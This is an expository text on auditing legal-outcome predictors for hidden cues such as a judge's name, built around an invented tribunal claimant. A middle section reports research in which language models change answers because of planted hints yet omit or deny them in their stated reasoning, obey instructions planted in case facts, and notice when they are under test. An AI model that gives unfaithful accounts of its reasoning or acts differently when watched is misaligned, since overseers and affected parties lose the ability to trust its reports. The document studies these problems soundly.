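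An auditor who finds one cue still has to look for others. In the bail study, people noticed the heavy faces only after the researchers had held grooming constant.

An auditor can test how well she finds hidden cues. A colleague could train a copy of the predictor on claims in which some harmless detail, such as the weekday of the dismissal, correlates with winning, and not tell her what the detail is. If she can't find it, then finding nothing in the real predictor is very weak evidence that it uses no impermissible cues. If she does find it, she has learned only how well she finds cues that a colleague could think of.

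## Can a language model's written reasons be taken as its reasons?

A predictor that outputs only "60%" for Marta Kowal leaves the auditor to work out why. A chatbot given the same summary will also argue that the dismissal was unfair because her employer dismissed her without a meeting, when a reasonable employer would first have asked about her back. This seems to make the audit easy, because an auditor could read the argument, find no mention of the judge's name or Kowal's Polish surname, and conclude that neither affected the prediction.

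That conclusion is safe only if the argument is *faithful*, meaning it describes what produced the answer. An argument can be legally sound without being faithful. Models learn legal writing partly from judgments, which judges write to justify decisions they have already made, so a model may learn to justify an outcome without learning to describe how it reached that outcome.

Many current models are reasoning models, which write a long working text, called the chain of thought or thinking text, before giving a final answer. A party to a case would normally see only the final answer.

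### Adding a cue and reading the reasons

The usual test of faithfulness begins like a substitution test:

1. Ask the model to decide a case, and record its answer.
2. Add a cue that favours a different answer, and ask again.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to the one the cue favours.
4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases acknowledge the cue.

faithfulness rate = (changed answers whose explanation acknowledges the cue) / (all answers that changed to match the cue)

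Suppose the auditor adds "an experienced employment judge expects this claim to fail" to 200 claims, and the model changes its prediction from a win to a loss in 50 of them. If the model mentions the judge's opinion in 20 of those 50 explanations, the rate is 40%. The other 150 claims don't count because their predictions didn't change.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. They added features to the prompts that favoured one answer, such as a pattern in the position of the correct options or an answer attributed to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their step-by-step explanations did not mention these features. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls this the foundational demonstration for modern language models and reports that some later reasoning models followed a hint in a question but denied seeing one.

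Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Explanations that did not acknowledge the hint tended to be longer than those that did, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily a faithful one. Rewarding correct answers in training raised acknowledgement rates only modestly before they levelled off.

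### Twelve reasoning models

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models from 2025 and early 2026, using 498 questions. Each of the six hints pointed to a wrong answer. One was a Stanford professor's opinion, and another was a statement that the model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation. Three others presented the answer as coming from the question's metadata, an automated grading system or a stolen answer key. The sixth moved the wrong answer to first place.

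The five written hints changed 10,276 answers. In 69.7% of these cases, the thinking text included an acknowledgment of relying on the hint, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4. The rate was 79% for the stolen answer key, 54% for the professor's opinion and 36% for the model's own earlier answer. The professor's opinion is probably the closest of the five to an impermissible cue in court, since it indicates who holds a view but gives no reason for it.

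Young also searched the thinking text and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint. This measure is cruder, but the differences are large. The table shows five of the 12 models.

| Model | Acknowledged reliance (grader) | Hint words in thinking text | Hint words in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
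| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The two models whose thinking text most often acknowledged the hint almost never mentioned it in their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap across 10,506 changed answers from 12 models. In 55.4% of cases only the thinking text acknowledged the hint, and in 11.8% neither text did, so about two thirds of the final answers left it out. Some of these omissions may be due to how short a final answer to a multiple-choice question can be. Even so, an auditor who received only the text addressed to the parties would miss most of the acknowledgments in the thinking text.

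These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Young's second method accepted any explanation that matched a list of phrases and sent only the rest to a panel of three language models. It gave a rate of 97% for the professor hint, while using Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader gave 54%. The two methods differ on explanations that mention that a professor favours option B but then argue for B on other grounds. Young's 75% for DeepSeek-R1 is also nearly double Anthropic's 39%. He suggests that his hints were more explicit and his grader more generous, and that the model may have been updated in the meantime.

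Some answers may also have changed by chance. Moving the target answer to first place produced 186 matching changes in 5,976 attempts. If 186 of the 650 changes in the "earlier answer" condition also happened by chance, no explanation could have acknowledged the cue as their cause, and the true acknowledgment rate in that condition would be about 50% rather than 36%.

Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. For a court predictor, the judge's name is a helpful hint because it helps predict the outcome. If the pattern holds for other models, experiments with misleading hints will overstate how often a model would mention the judge.

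### Leaving the cue out, or putting a lawful reason in its place

Suppose a model decides for Kowal when she is called Cole and against her under her own name. Its explanation might list the same facts both times and end with a different conclusion. Or it might add a new argument, such as that a meeting would have been pointless after eleven absences. Neither explanation mentions her surname, but the one with the new argument is harder to catch because it looks complete and lawful. Hint experiments usually count both as the same failure.

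*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found something close to the first pattern. When a model reached opposite answers to the same question, its two explanations were 96% as similar as explanations that reached the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed significantly along with its answer. The similarity is suspicious, but an honest judge in a close case would also list the same considerations before deciding either way.

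The paired decisions published by Arcuschin and colleagues show the second pattern. In one pair, two loan applications with identical finances differed by one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and gave the debt-to-income ratio as the reason, but approved the other with the explanation that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. In another pair, Gemma 3 27B called borrowing for a holiday a "significant red flag" when the applicant wrote casually, but judged the risk acceptable when they wrote formally.

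A single pair is weak evidence, because any change of wording can flip some decisions. In the religion test, the published effect size and p-value imply that roughly 355 of 2,500 decisions flipped, about 225 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If the 130 were noise, about 130 of the 225 probably were too, which leaves about 95 flips due to religion, and we can't tell whether the published pair is one of them.

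The overall finding still holds after this correction. The explanations cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped cases, or about 44. Even if all 44 were among the 95 flips that religion caused, more than half of those 95 had explanations that didn't cite it. The evidence is stronger for writing style. By the same calculation, style caused about 65 flips, and only about three explanations cited it.

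Language models that grade other texts behave similarly. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two texts and give a short reason. They labelled one text as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. The swap moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories by 71 percentage points, yet it never mentioned the dates in its reasons. When comparing factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its reasons, but the swap still moved its choices by 32 points. A model that discloses a cue may therefore still rely on it. These are older models, and the request for a concise reason left them little room to disclose the cue.

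*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) changed the labels on summaries and found that graders often produced reasons to fit the new label. Asking for more structured reasoning reduced this, although the study gives no confidence intervals.

Human judges can also give written reasons that omit a factor that influenced their decisions. In Spamann and Klöhn's war crimes experiment, the judges' decisions varied with the defendant's character, but their written reasons never mentioned it.

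### Tests on legal decisions

Few studies have tested faithfulness on legal decisions, and those that come closest use different designs.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, test whether the reasons a model gives affect its verdict. They keep the facts of a case the same, replace the statute or precedent the model cited with an unrelated one, and use the model's internal activity to track which verdict it is heading towards. In Kowal's case, this would mean replacing the law on unfair dismissal with a provision about shipwrecks. If the verdict stays the same, it did not depend on the citation.

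They conclude that when a model names an authority, this is a poor sign that its verdict depends on that authority. The mismatch remained in larger models and in one built for legal reasoning. Five models obeyed an improper instruction planted in the case facts 73% to 96% of the time, far more often than the swap changed their verdicts.

The swap fairly tests whether the verdict depends on the citation, but a model could fail it and still be relying on the law. A competent lawyer who found a shipwreck provision in a dismissal case would assume a mistake and decide the case under the right law. A model that learned employment law in training could do the same.

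In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), language models chose between applicants for immigration. They stated that gender should not influence such decisions, but their choices slightly favoured women. The models were stating a principle rather than explaining particular decisions, so this is only indirect evidence about whether their explanations are faithful. But it shows that asking a model which factors should influence a decision cannot replace testing how its choices change when those factors are varied.

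*JPO* (2026), which trains a model to predict Chinese criminal sentences, shows how unfaithful reasons can get into a legal predictor. A "teacher" model that had seen both the case and the real judgment wrote explanations for the predictor to learn from. Without restrictions, the teacher reasoned backwards from the outcome. Requiring it to reason forward from the facts improved the trained model's sentencing predictions. It also made those predictions more responsive to changes in the facts, which were tested on 500 cases where lawyers had changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs.

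*JPO* takes this responsiveness as evidence that the written reasoning drives the prediction. But a predictor that writes no explanation could also respond to the quantity of drugs. To test the reasoning, researchers would have to change the quantity in the written explanation while keeping the facts the same.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that recent frontier models often write that they may be in a test. Their behaviour in staged cases is therefore weaker evidence of what they would do with real ones.

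### When the task needs the reasoning

Defenders of written reasoning reply that these experiments use questions a model can answer without writing out any reasoning. On a hard enough problem, a model has to write out intermediate steps, much as most people need paper for long division, so the text is part of how it reaches the answer. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that even imperfectly faithful reasoning can reveal bad behaviour.

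*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measures how far models' answers depend on their written steps. For Claude Opus and DeepSeek-V3.2, dependence peaked at only 35% and 28%, on inputs with conflicting signals, such as a film review that praised the story and criticised the acting. GPT-OSS-120B reached 30% on such inputs and 43% on multi-step arithmetic. For MiniMax-M2.5, dependence was at least 66% on every task. Legal disputes contain many conflicting signals, so the reply has some merit, but how much depends on the model.

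Predicting a court's decision often doesn't require written reasoning. A program that only added up weights for three-word phrases scored higher than DeepSeek on the Employment Tribunal claims that Watson and colleagues studied. A language model could rely on the same patterns and write its argument afterwards.

Even when a model needs its written steps, they may not disclose everything that shaped them. Arcuschin and colleagues make this point in general terms, and Young's figures fit it. MiniMax-M2.5 acknowledged 73% of the hints that changed its answers, while GPT-OSS-120B, whose written steps mattered much less in the other study, acknowledged 85%. In Kowal's case, the judge's name could affect how strictly a model interprets the employer's duty to hold a meeting. Every later step might follow properly from that interpretation without mentioning the name.

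Training a model to reason at length has had mixed effects. Young cites Feng and colleagues, who found reasoning models much more faithful than ordinary ones. Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model with an ordinary model from the same family on loan decisions and found the same number of unmentioned biases in both. In the Chinese sentencing tests by Hu and colleagues, a reasoning model was not significantly fairer than the others. Writing out the reasoning may still make biases smaller. Arcuschin and colleagues found effects of 3 to 5 percentage points in hiring, compared with 6 to 12 in an earlier study, and attribute the difference partly to step-by-step reasoning.

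A more modest defence is that an explanation is useful if it helps people predict what the model will do next. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested this with language models in place of users as the predictors. Reading a model's explanation helped them predict its answers to altered questions. But explanations written after the answer helped about as much as step-by-step reasoning, with average gains of 0.315 and 0.302 for the weaker of the two predictors. So the benefit doesn't seem to depend on the text having produced the answer.

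*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a colleague's remark might lead a judge to reread the file and find a missed deadline that decides the case. Her judgment would properly cite the deadline and leave out the remark. A model's explanation could be incomplete in the same harmless way. One could check by giving the model the explanation without the hint and seeing whether it still reaches the answer it gave with the hint. But when the cue is impermissible, the omission matters even if the stated reasons are genuine. If Kowal's surname prompts a model to look for a missed deadline, the model may never look for one when the claimant is called Cole.

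### Checking the argument on its merits

The second reply is that we can judge an argument without knowing where it came from. Kowal's lawyer can't dismiss a good point just because the employer paid someone to make it. If a model cites the right law, applies it to the right facts and reaches a conclusion that follows, the argument is sound regardless of what happened inside the model.

Checking the merits of written reasons catches faults. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had models draft decisions for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. A key weakness was that the models cited irrelevant or nonexistent provisions, errors a lawyer can find from the text alone. Restricting the justification to provisions and facts already extracted from the file reduced that risk.

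A written argument can support a result without showing why the model chose that result. In a close case, good arguments exist on both sides. Suppose a model decides close dismissal claims in favour of claimants with English surnames and against those with Polish ones, and writes a competent argument each time. A reviewer who read the decisions one by one could approve them all. The pattern would appear only if someone changed the surnames or compared many decisions. A sound justification is therefore not evidence that the surname had no influence, whether or not it is enough in law.

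An auditor can test how much a particular argument proves by asking the same model to argue for the opposite result. If the case against Kowal is plainly worse, perhaps because it has to ignore the missing meeting, the merits may well explain the decision. If experienced lawyers can't say which argument is better, something other than the merits may have decided it, and the auditor has to go back to changing the cues.

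## Does removing the cue solve the problem?

If an auditor finds that Marta Kowal's predictor relies on the judge's name, deleting the name and retraining the model may change little, because other details of a claim can carry the same information.

Suppose ten judges in a region hear equal numbers of equally strong claims. Judge A upholds 70% of them and the other nine uphold 40%. A model without the name still has the tribunal office, the year and the wording of the summary. Only Judge A and three colleagues sit at Kowal's office, and two of those colleagues had retired by the year of her hearing. Judge A writes "the claimant contends" in 80% of summaries, while the remaining colleague does so in 10%. If Kowal's summary contains the phrase, the probability that Judge A decided her claim is

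0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

| What the model has | Probability of Judge A | Predicted chance of a win |
|---|---|---|
| None of these details | 10% | 43% |
| Office | 25% | 47.5% |
| Office and year | 50% | 55% |
| Office, year and phrase | 89% | 67% |
| Judge's name | 100% | 70% |

Deleting the judge's name lowers the prediction by only three points. The model can still learn that this combination of office, year and phrase goes with more wins, without identifying the judge.

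Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) point out in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that if a function g can compute the cue z from the remaining data x, then any model f(x, z) has an equivalent f(x, g(x)) that never takes z as an input. They argue that the second model should be just as legally suspect. Some organisations infer missing traits on purpose. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021) describes a popular method that estimates people's race from their surname and location.

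Removing the cue has had mixed results in practice. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested this on four policy problems. Removing the protected trait made the models somewhat fairer on the two education problems and made no difference on the housing safety problem. On the fourth problem, which concerned inmates' mental health, removing race made the models slightly less fair.

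A developer can also use the trait during training to equalise results between groups, then withhold it when the model makes predictions. Lipton and colleagues tested this on invented hiring data in which employers had hired on work experience alone, and men had more of it. The model got close to equal hiring rates for men and women by using hair length. It rejected some short-haired women whom an ordinary model would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men. A tribunal predictor trained this way might raise the predicted chances of everyone who files at an office with many Polish claimants, without raising them for a Polish claimant who files elsewhere.

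### Training a model to ignore a cue

Developers can leave a cue in the text and train the model not to retain it. Santosh and colleagues did this in their 2022 study of the European Court of Human Rights, using a data set with an unusually clear shortcut.

The model had to predict "violation" or "non-violation". The 7,100 training cases were split evenly between the two labels, but 2,608 of the 3,549 labelled "non-violation" were inadmissible. The court had rejected these on formal or procedural grounds, such as a missed deadline, without deciding whether the state had violated anyone's rights. Almost all of them began with a stock sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In admissible cases, that information was in a separate section that the data set left out.

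As a result, the word "represented" appeared in 68% of the non-violation cases and 17% of the violation cases. The paper's text links the word to violations, but its counts show the opposite. A program that predicted "non-violation" whenever it found this word, and "violation" otherwise, would be right in about three quarters of the training cases. Paragraph numbers were another cue. The omitted section came first and used up the low numbers, so the first number in the remaining text averaged 6.1 in violation cases and 1.8 in the others.

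The researchers looked for such words by training small decision trees, each at most three questions deep, to predict the outcome from single words. They noted the words each tree used and removed them before training the next, so that it would use different ones. An expert on the court then marked the words that had no place in legal reasoning, which for this task were "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph". Reading a short list takes an expert far less time than annotating thousands of cases.

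The next step was adversarial training, which sets two parts of a network against each other. A component F turns the text x into a list of numbers, and a classifier C uses the list to predict the outcome y. For each cue k, a discriminator Dₖ tries to predict the value of the cue, yₖ, from the same list. L is the loss, which is larger when a prediction is worse. Training adjusts each discriminator to minimise

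L(Dₖ(F(x)), yₖ)

and adjusts F and C to minimise

L(C(F(x)), y) − Σ λₖ L(Dₖ(F(x)), yₖ)

Because of the minus sign, F's total loss falls as the discriminators' losses rise, and λₖ sets by how much. Suppose there is one cue with two possible values, and λ is 0.5. A version of F that keeps the cue has an outcome loss of 0.40 and a discriminator loss of 0.20, so its total is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. A version that hides the cue predicts the outcome slightly worse, with a loss of 0.45, but reduces the discriminator to chance, with a loss of 0.69. Its total is 0.45 − 0.345 = 0.105, so training favours hiding the cue.

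Santosh and colleagues deleted the paragraph numbers from the text and used adversarial training to hide three other cues: the accused state, the length of the text and the eight words.

### More agreement, similar accuracy

To check whether the models now relied on better parts of the text, the researchers had the same expert mark the paragraphs that pointed to a violation in 25 test cases. For each case, they selected as many paragraphs as she had marked, taking those with the highest integrated-gradients scores, and counted how many matched hers.

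| Model | Macro-F1 | Agreement with expert |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of paragraphs | – | 28.2% |
| Original | 81.2 | 29.7% |
| Paragraph numbers deleted | 82.7 | 31.5% |
| Also hiding the state | 81.2 | 33.4% |
| Also hiding the length | 82.0 | 33.6% |
| Also hiding the eight words | 82.0 | 33.8% |
| Also hiding all three | 81.5 | 34.5% |

Hiding the cues barely reduced accuracy, and agreement with the expert rose by about five points. Even so, she had not marked about two thirds of the paragraphs that the best model ranked highest. The gain in agreement from adversarial training alone, from 31.5% to 34.5%, was statistically significant on the test cases (p = 0.013) but not on the 25 validation cases (p = 0.164). The same expert also chose the words to hide, so the higher agreement may reflect her own view of the cases more than one that lawyers share.

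The strongest evidence of a shortcut comes from a simpler test, in which the researchers deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases without retraining the original model. Its macro-F1 fell from 81 to 51. A model trained without the numbers scored 83. The original model had therefore relied heavily on the numbers, even though other information could replace them. In the Employment Tribunal study by Watson and colleagues, retraining without suspect phrases also had little effect on accuracy.

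That replacement information need not be legally relevant. Suppose a model recognises every inadmissible case and predicts "violation" for all the rest. With the same mix of cases as in the training data, it would achieve a macro-F1 of about 86.5 without assessing any complaint, a higher score than any model in the study achieved. Santosh and colleagues suspect that their cleaned models shifted partly to other irrelevant cues, which may be harder for an expert to spot.

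Hiding words can also remove lawful reasons for a prediction. For related tasks, such as predicting which rights a state had violated, the expert's list included "detained", "investigation" and "religious". She reasoned that "religious" alone does not indicate the content of a legal rule. But a state can violate the right to life by failing to investigate a killing, so hiding "investigation" may remove information the model should use.

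Chen and colleagues tried to avoid word lists. In their model, software picks out subjects, verbs and objects, and the network gives less weight to connections involving other words. This reduces the influence of punctuation and stock phrases. But grammar cannot separate permitted facts from forbidden ones, because an applicant's nationality can also be part of a subject or object.

### Is the cue really gone?

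A discriminator's failure to detect a cue is weak evidence that the cue is gone. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a model to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, which they inferred largely from dialect. By the end of training, the discriminator predicted race with 49% accuracy, no better than chance. They then trained a new classifier of the same design on the finished model's internal representations, and it predicted race with 56% accuracy. Without adversarial training, race could be predicted with 64.5% accuracy, so the method had removed some of the information but not all. Santosh and colleagues do not report such a test.

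The remaining information may do no harm if the model does not use it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, therefore test use directly, on cases where the cue points the wrong way. For Kowal's predictor, these would be claims that lenient judges rejected and strict judges upheld. Their score compares the model's accuracy on those cases with that of a clean model, trained on data in which the cue never varies:

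spuriousness = |1 − (model's accuracy / clean model's accuracy)|

If the clean model gets 70% of these claims right and the treated model 56%, the score is 0.2. On three of Kumar and colleagues' four data sets, adversarial training did not significantly reduce the score. When they applied adversarial training to a classifier that did not use the cue, the classifier began to use it. They explain that the discriminator can fail to detect the cue even when the model's internal numbers still contain it, and that keeping the cue can make the main predictions more confident. They recommend testing any removal method on a clean model first, to see whether the model stays clean.

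Results on legal data are also discouraging. In *FairLex*, Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) tried adversarial removal and three other methods on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the United States, Switzerland and China. None consistently narrowed the gaps in performance between groups. These gaps don't measure reliance, however, since a model can be equally accurate for two groups and still use group membership.

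Researchers have since developed stronger methods. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that existing techniques still left information that a nonlinear classifier could recover, and proposes one that resists such classifiers. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) adds a mathematical guarantee. Its method trains one network to compress the model's internal numbers into a list that is statistically independent of the cue, and a second to rebuild the original numbers from that list plus the cue. If both networks succeed perfectly, the list contains everything in the original numbers except the cue, but real training only comes close to this.

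The guarantee also assumes that the permitted information is independent of the cue, which is often false in court records. Suppose Judge A hears most of the region's whistleblowing claims. The type of claim then helps predict who the judge is, so no method can keep all the information about the type while erasing all the information about the judge.

### Modelling the judge openly

Sójka and colleagues took the opposite approach with 13,937 Employment Tribunal decisions. Their model stores a separate list of numbers for each judge, which it learns from that judge's decisions. For each possible outcome, a "gate" between 0 and 1 controls how much of this list reaches the prediction. If c is the list of numbers computed from the text and v the judge's list, then

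gate = σ(W[c; v] + b)

new list = c + tanh(W′[c; gate × v] + b′)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets W, W′, b and b′. When the gate is 0, the judge's list has no effect.

With a small language model reading the text, macro-F1 was 49.6 without the judge and 52.7 with the gated judge. Adding the judge's name to the prompt of a larger model raised its score by a similar amount, from 57.2 to 60.1. Combining the larger model with the gate gave the best score, 65.2.

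The separate list makes it easy to measure reliance on the judge. The researchers ran a substitution test, replacing the judge in each test case with 32 others in turn, and calculated how far the predicted probabilities moved:

KL divergence = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the original probability of an outcome, q is its probability after the swap, and the sum covers all four outcomes. The average divergence was 0.141 for the best model and 0.055 for a model that received the judge's name in its prompt, so the more accurate model was much more sensitive to the judge. For scale, suppose Kowal's 60% chance of winning drops and her 25% chance of losing rises by the same amount. A divergence of 0.055 corresponds to a drop to 45%, and 0.141 to a drop to about 36%.

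Once the judge has a separate input, a developer can neutralise it by averaging the predictions over all J judges:

neutral prediction = (1 / J) × Σ P(win | text, judge j)

In the invented region, this gives (70 + 9 × 40) / 10 = 43% for any claim as strong as Kowal's. The office, the year and "the claimant contends" no longer matter, because a model given the judge's name can learn that they add no further information. Sójka and colleagues measured reliance but did not report predictions with the judge averaged out or held fixed, so nobody knows how well this would work with their model.

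Removing the cue could fail if the text still carries information about the judge. The summaries come from the judgments, and some judges had as few as two cases in the training data. The model can learn little about each of these judges directly, so it may give weight to a phrase that several of them share. Averaging over the judge's list would not remove the effect of that phrase.

Hiding the cue and modelling it openly both require someone to have suspected the cue and recorded its value for the training cases, so a developer cannot use adversarial training to avoid collecting judges' names or claimants' ethnic origin. With the open model, an auditor can measure reliance on the cue by changing one input. The same model can also give Kowal's lawyer a forecast for her actual judge and give a researcher the neutral figure. But anyone who has the model can switch the cue back on, and the law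 may forbid the input altogether. French law restricts the analysis of judges' identities, and *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* notes that American law forbids race as an input to consumer lending models.

If a tribunal office assigns claims to judges at random, an auditor can run the same check on either kind of model. Each judge then gets a similar mix of claims, so a model that has stopped using the judge's identity should give each judge's claims about the same average chance of winning. If the average for Judge A's claims is still ten percentage points higher than for other judges' claims, the text is probably revealing the judge.

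### When past decisions carry the cue

All these methods change what a model uses to predict past decisions. If the cue influenced those decisions, its influence is also in the labels, which cleaning the inputs does not change.

Suppose 100 claimants with Polish surnames and 100 with English surnames bring claims, and half of each group should win in law. The tribunal decides every claim correctly except for ten good claims from the Polish group, which it rejects. A predictor that applied the law perfectly would match 95% of the tribunal's decisions. A predictor that had also learned which good claims the tribunal rejects would match 100%. A developer who chose the more accurate predictor would therefore choose the one that had learned the tribunal's prejudice, and testing on more of the tribunal's decisions would favour the same predictor.

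Suppose the developer removes the surname and every proxy for it. The tribunal upheld 90 of the 100 good claims, so the model gives each of them a 90% chance. This treats the groups equally by spreading the effect of the prejudice over everyone. The developer could instead include the surname in the model and then set it to "English" for every claimant, which would give the correct prediction of 100%. But the developer would have to know that the tribunal had treated the English group correctly. The records alone are equally consistent with a tribunal that was too generous to that group.

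Averaging over judges has the same weakness, because it removes the differences between them but keeps whatever they share. Asylum judges in one court can differ enormously in how often they refuse claims, and their average refusal rate is not necessarily the right one.

Past prejudice can also make permitted facts predictive. If judges tended to disbelieve warehouse workers about back pain because many of those workers were migrants, back-pain claims from warehouses would usually fail in the records. Judges may consider both the injury and the workplace, so an audit for impermissible cues would not flag either. Chalkidis and colleagues warn that historical legal data tend to reflect the biases of societies and legal institutions, and that models may reinforce those biases.

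Some faulty labels are easy to correct. The human rights court records which applications were inadmissible, so researchers can stop labelling them "non-violation". A later data set that Santosh and colleagues used contains only admissible cases. Labels that reflect prejudice are harder to correct because no court records which of its decisions were due to prejudice.

### What could replace past outcomes?

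Later events provide a partial check in some areas. With bail, researchers can find out whether released defendants fled or were arrested again, but not what jailed defendants would have done. In Kowal's case, no later event can show whether the dismissal was unfair.

Appeals are another possible standard, but a decision that nobody appealed is not necessarily correct, because the losing party has to bring the appeal and many people who lose have neither the money nor the advice to do so. Appeal courts may also review only part of a decision. Chalkidis and colleagues note that the Swiss Federal Supreme Court often considers only small parts of the earlier ruling.

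A developer can also set requirements that don't depend on knowing the correct outcome. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on pairs of texts that differ only in the cue and requiring the model to treat both the same. This avoids teaching the model to copy the tribunal's treatment of Polish surnames. But a model that rejected every claim would also meet this requirement, so the developer still needs another standard for judging the merits.

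The most direct replacement is to have several experienced lawyers decide a sample of old claims again from the full files, with names and other cues removed, and to use their majority view as the label. The experts' low scores in the study by Watson and colleagues are a poor guide to how well this would work, because the experts were predicting the tribunal's decisions from short summaries rather than deciding claims themselves. Full files would take much longer to read, and the lawyers could share the tribunal's prejudices or infer the removed cues.

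Re-deciding a sample costs far less than relabelling a whole data set, and it can show whether the old labels are contaminated. In the invented example, suppose the lawyers review the 100 good claims and disagree with the tribunal on ten of them, all brought by claimants with Polish surnames. If surnames had nothing to do with the errors, the chance of all ten falling in that group would be about 1 in 1,700. Detecting a weaker prejudice would take a much larger sample, particularly if the lawyers often disagreed with one another.

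## If the outcomes are right, why check the reasons?

Suppose Marta Kowal's tribunal uses a predictor to advise its judges. A panel of experienced lawyers re-decides a sample of old claims from the full files and agrees with the predictor on 97% of them. An auditor then shows that the predictor gives weight to the judge's name. The developer can fairly ask what harm that does. People hold four main positions on this, often with different kinds of decision in mind.

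### Demonstrated accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London defended this position in 2019, writing about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium stabilises mood. They justified using these drugs by the fact that patients got better. Convincing explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing more breast tissue would make cancer less likely to return, which clinical trials eventually showed was false. London concludes that where we understand causes poorly, a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice".

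He adds that doctors are opaque too. A doctor who judges how a patient's age or other illnesses will affect a treatment draws on associations she may be unable to state. A model's accuracy is easier to measure and improve than hers.

London would restrict each model to the task for which researchers have validated it, test it on data from varied settings, compare it with current practice in prospective trials, and keep checking it after release. One of his examples is a neural network that rated asthma patients as less likely than others to die of pneumonia. Critics saw this as a dangerous error that only a readable model would expose. London replies that the network was right about patients who receive normal care, because hospitals usually send asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care. It would be a mistake, though, to use its scores to decide who needs intensive care.

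A 2025 review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical system that cannot explain its outputs.

London's argument is weaker for courts, partly because accuracy is hard to measure there. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the legal tasks that matter most are the hardest to evaluate, because reasonable people disagree about the right answer. Past judgments are a poor check, which is why the invented example needed a panel of lawyers.

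The other difficulty is that in law, the reasons determine which outcome is right. Aspirin relieves pain even if our theory of why it works is wrong. But if Kowal should win, she should win because of the rule that an employer must act reasonably. London himself expects explanations from structural engineers, because they know the relevant causes well. Law is closer to engineering than to medicine here, since people wrote the rules and published them. His argument therefore supports using a black box to forecast a court's decision much more than using one to advise the judge.

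### When the hospital changes

Even someone who cares only about accuracy has a reason to ask what a model uses, because a shortcut can stop working.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups announced models that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. Their data often came from different sources for infected and uninfected patients. Anything that revealed an image's source, such as the style of the letters marking the patient's left or right side, therefore also revealed the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, trained models on data of this kind. The models' AUC was nearly perfect (about 0.99) on new images from the same sources but fell to between 0.70 and 0.80 on images from other hospitals. Attribution maps and altered images showed that the models responded to text markers, the edges of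 the picture and the position of the shoulders, as well as to the lungs.

In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied models that pick up a patient's age, sex or race from a scan and use it as a shortcut to predict disease. Retraining could close the gaps in error rates between groups at the original hospitals, but the improvement often did not carry over to new ones. The models that were fairest at new hospitals tended to be those that encoded the least demographic information.

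London's supporters can reply that the COVID-19 study supports their view, because testing at a second hospital exposed the failure without anyone having to look inside the model. This is a good reply, but a developer who knows what the model used can spot the problem before any data from a second hospital exist, and can see what needs fixing. For a tribunal predictor, the equivalent test would use cases from another office or a later year. If the predictor relies on Judge A's name, its accuracy will probably fall once she retires.

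The practical argument has a larger gap, because it doesn't cover impermissible cues that predict outcomes everywhere. The X-ray models failed visibly because whether a patient has the virus doesn't depend on the hospital's habits. But if every tribunal in the country were slightly prejudiced against claimants with Polish surnames, a predictor that had learned this prejudice would score well in Leeds, in Bristol and again next year. Objecting to a stable, widespread prejudice therefore requires a different argument.

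### Only models that people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers of important systems should build models that people can read directly. It mainly criticizes separate explanations that are fitted to a black box afterwards. Such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the black box would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody knows which people those are.

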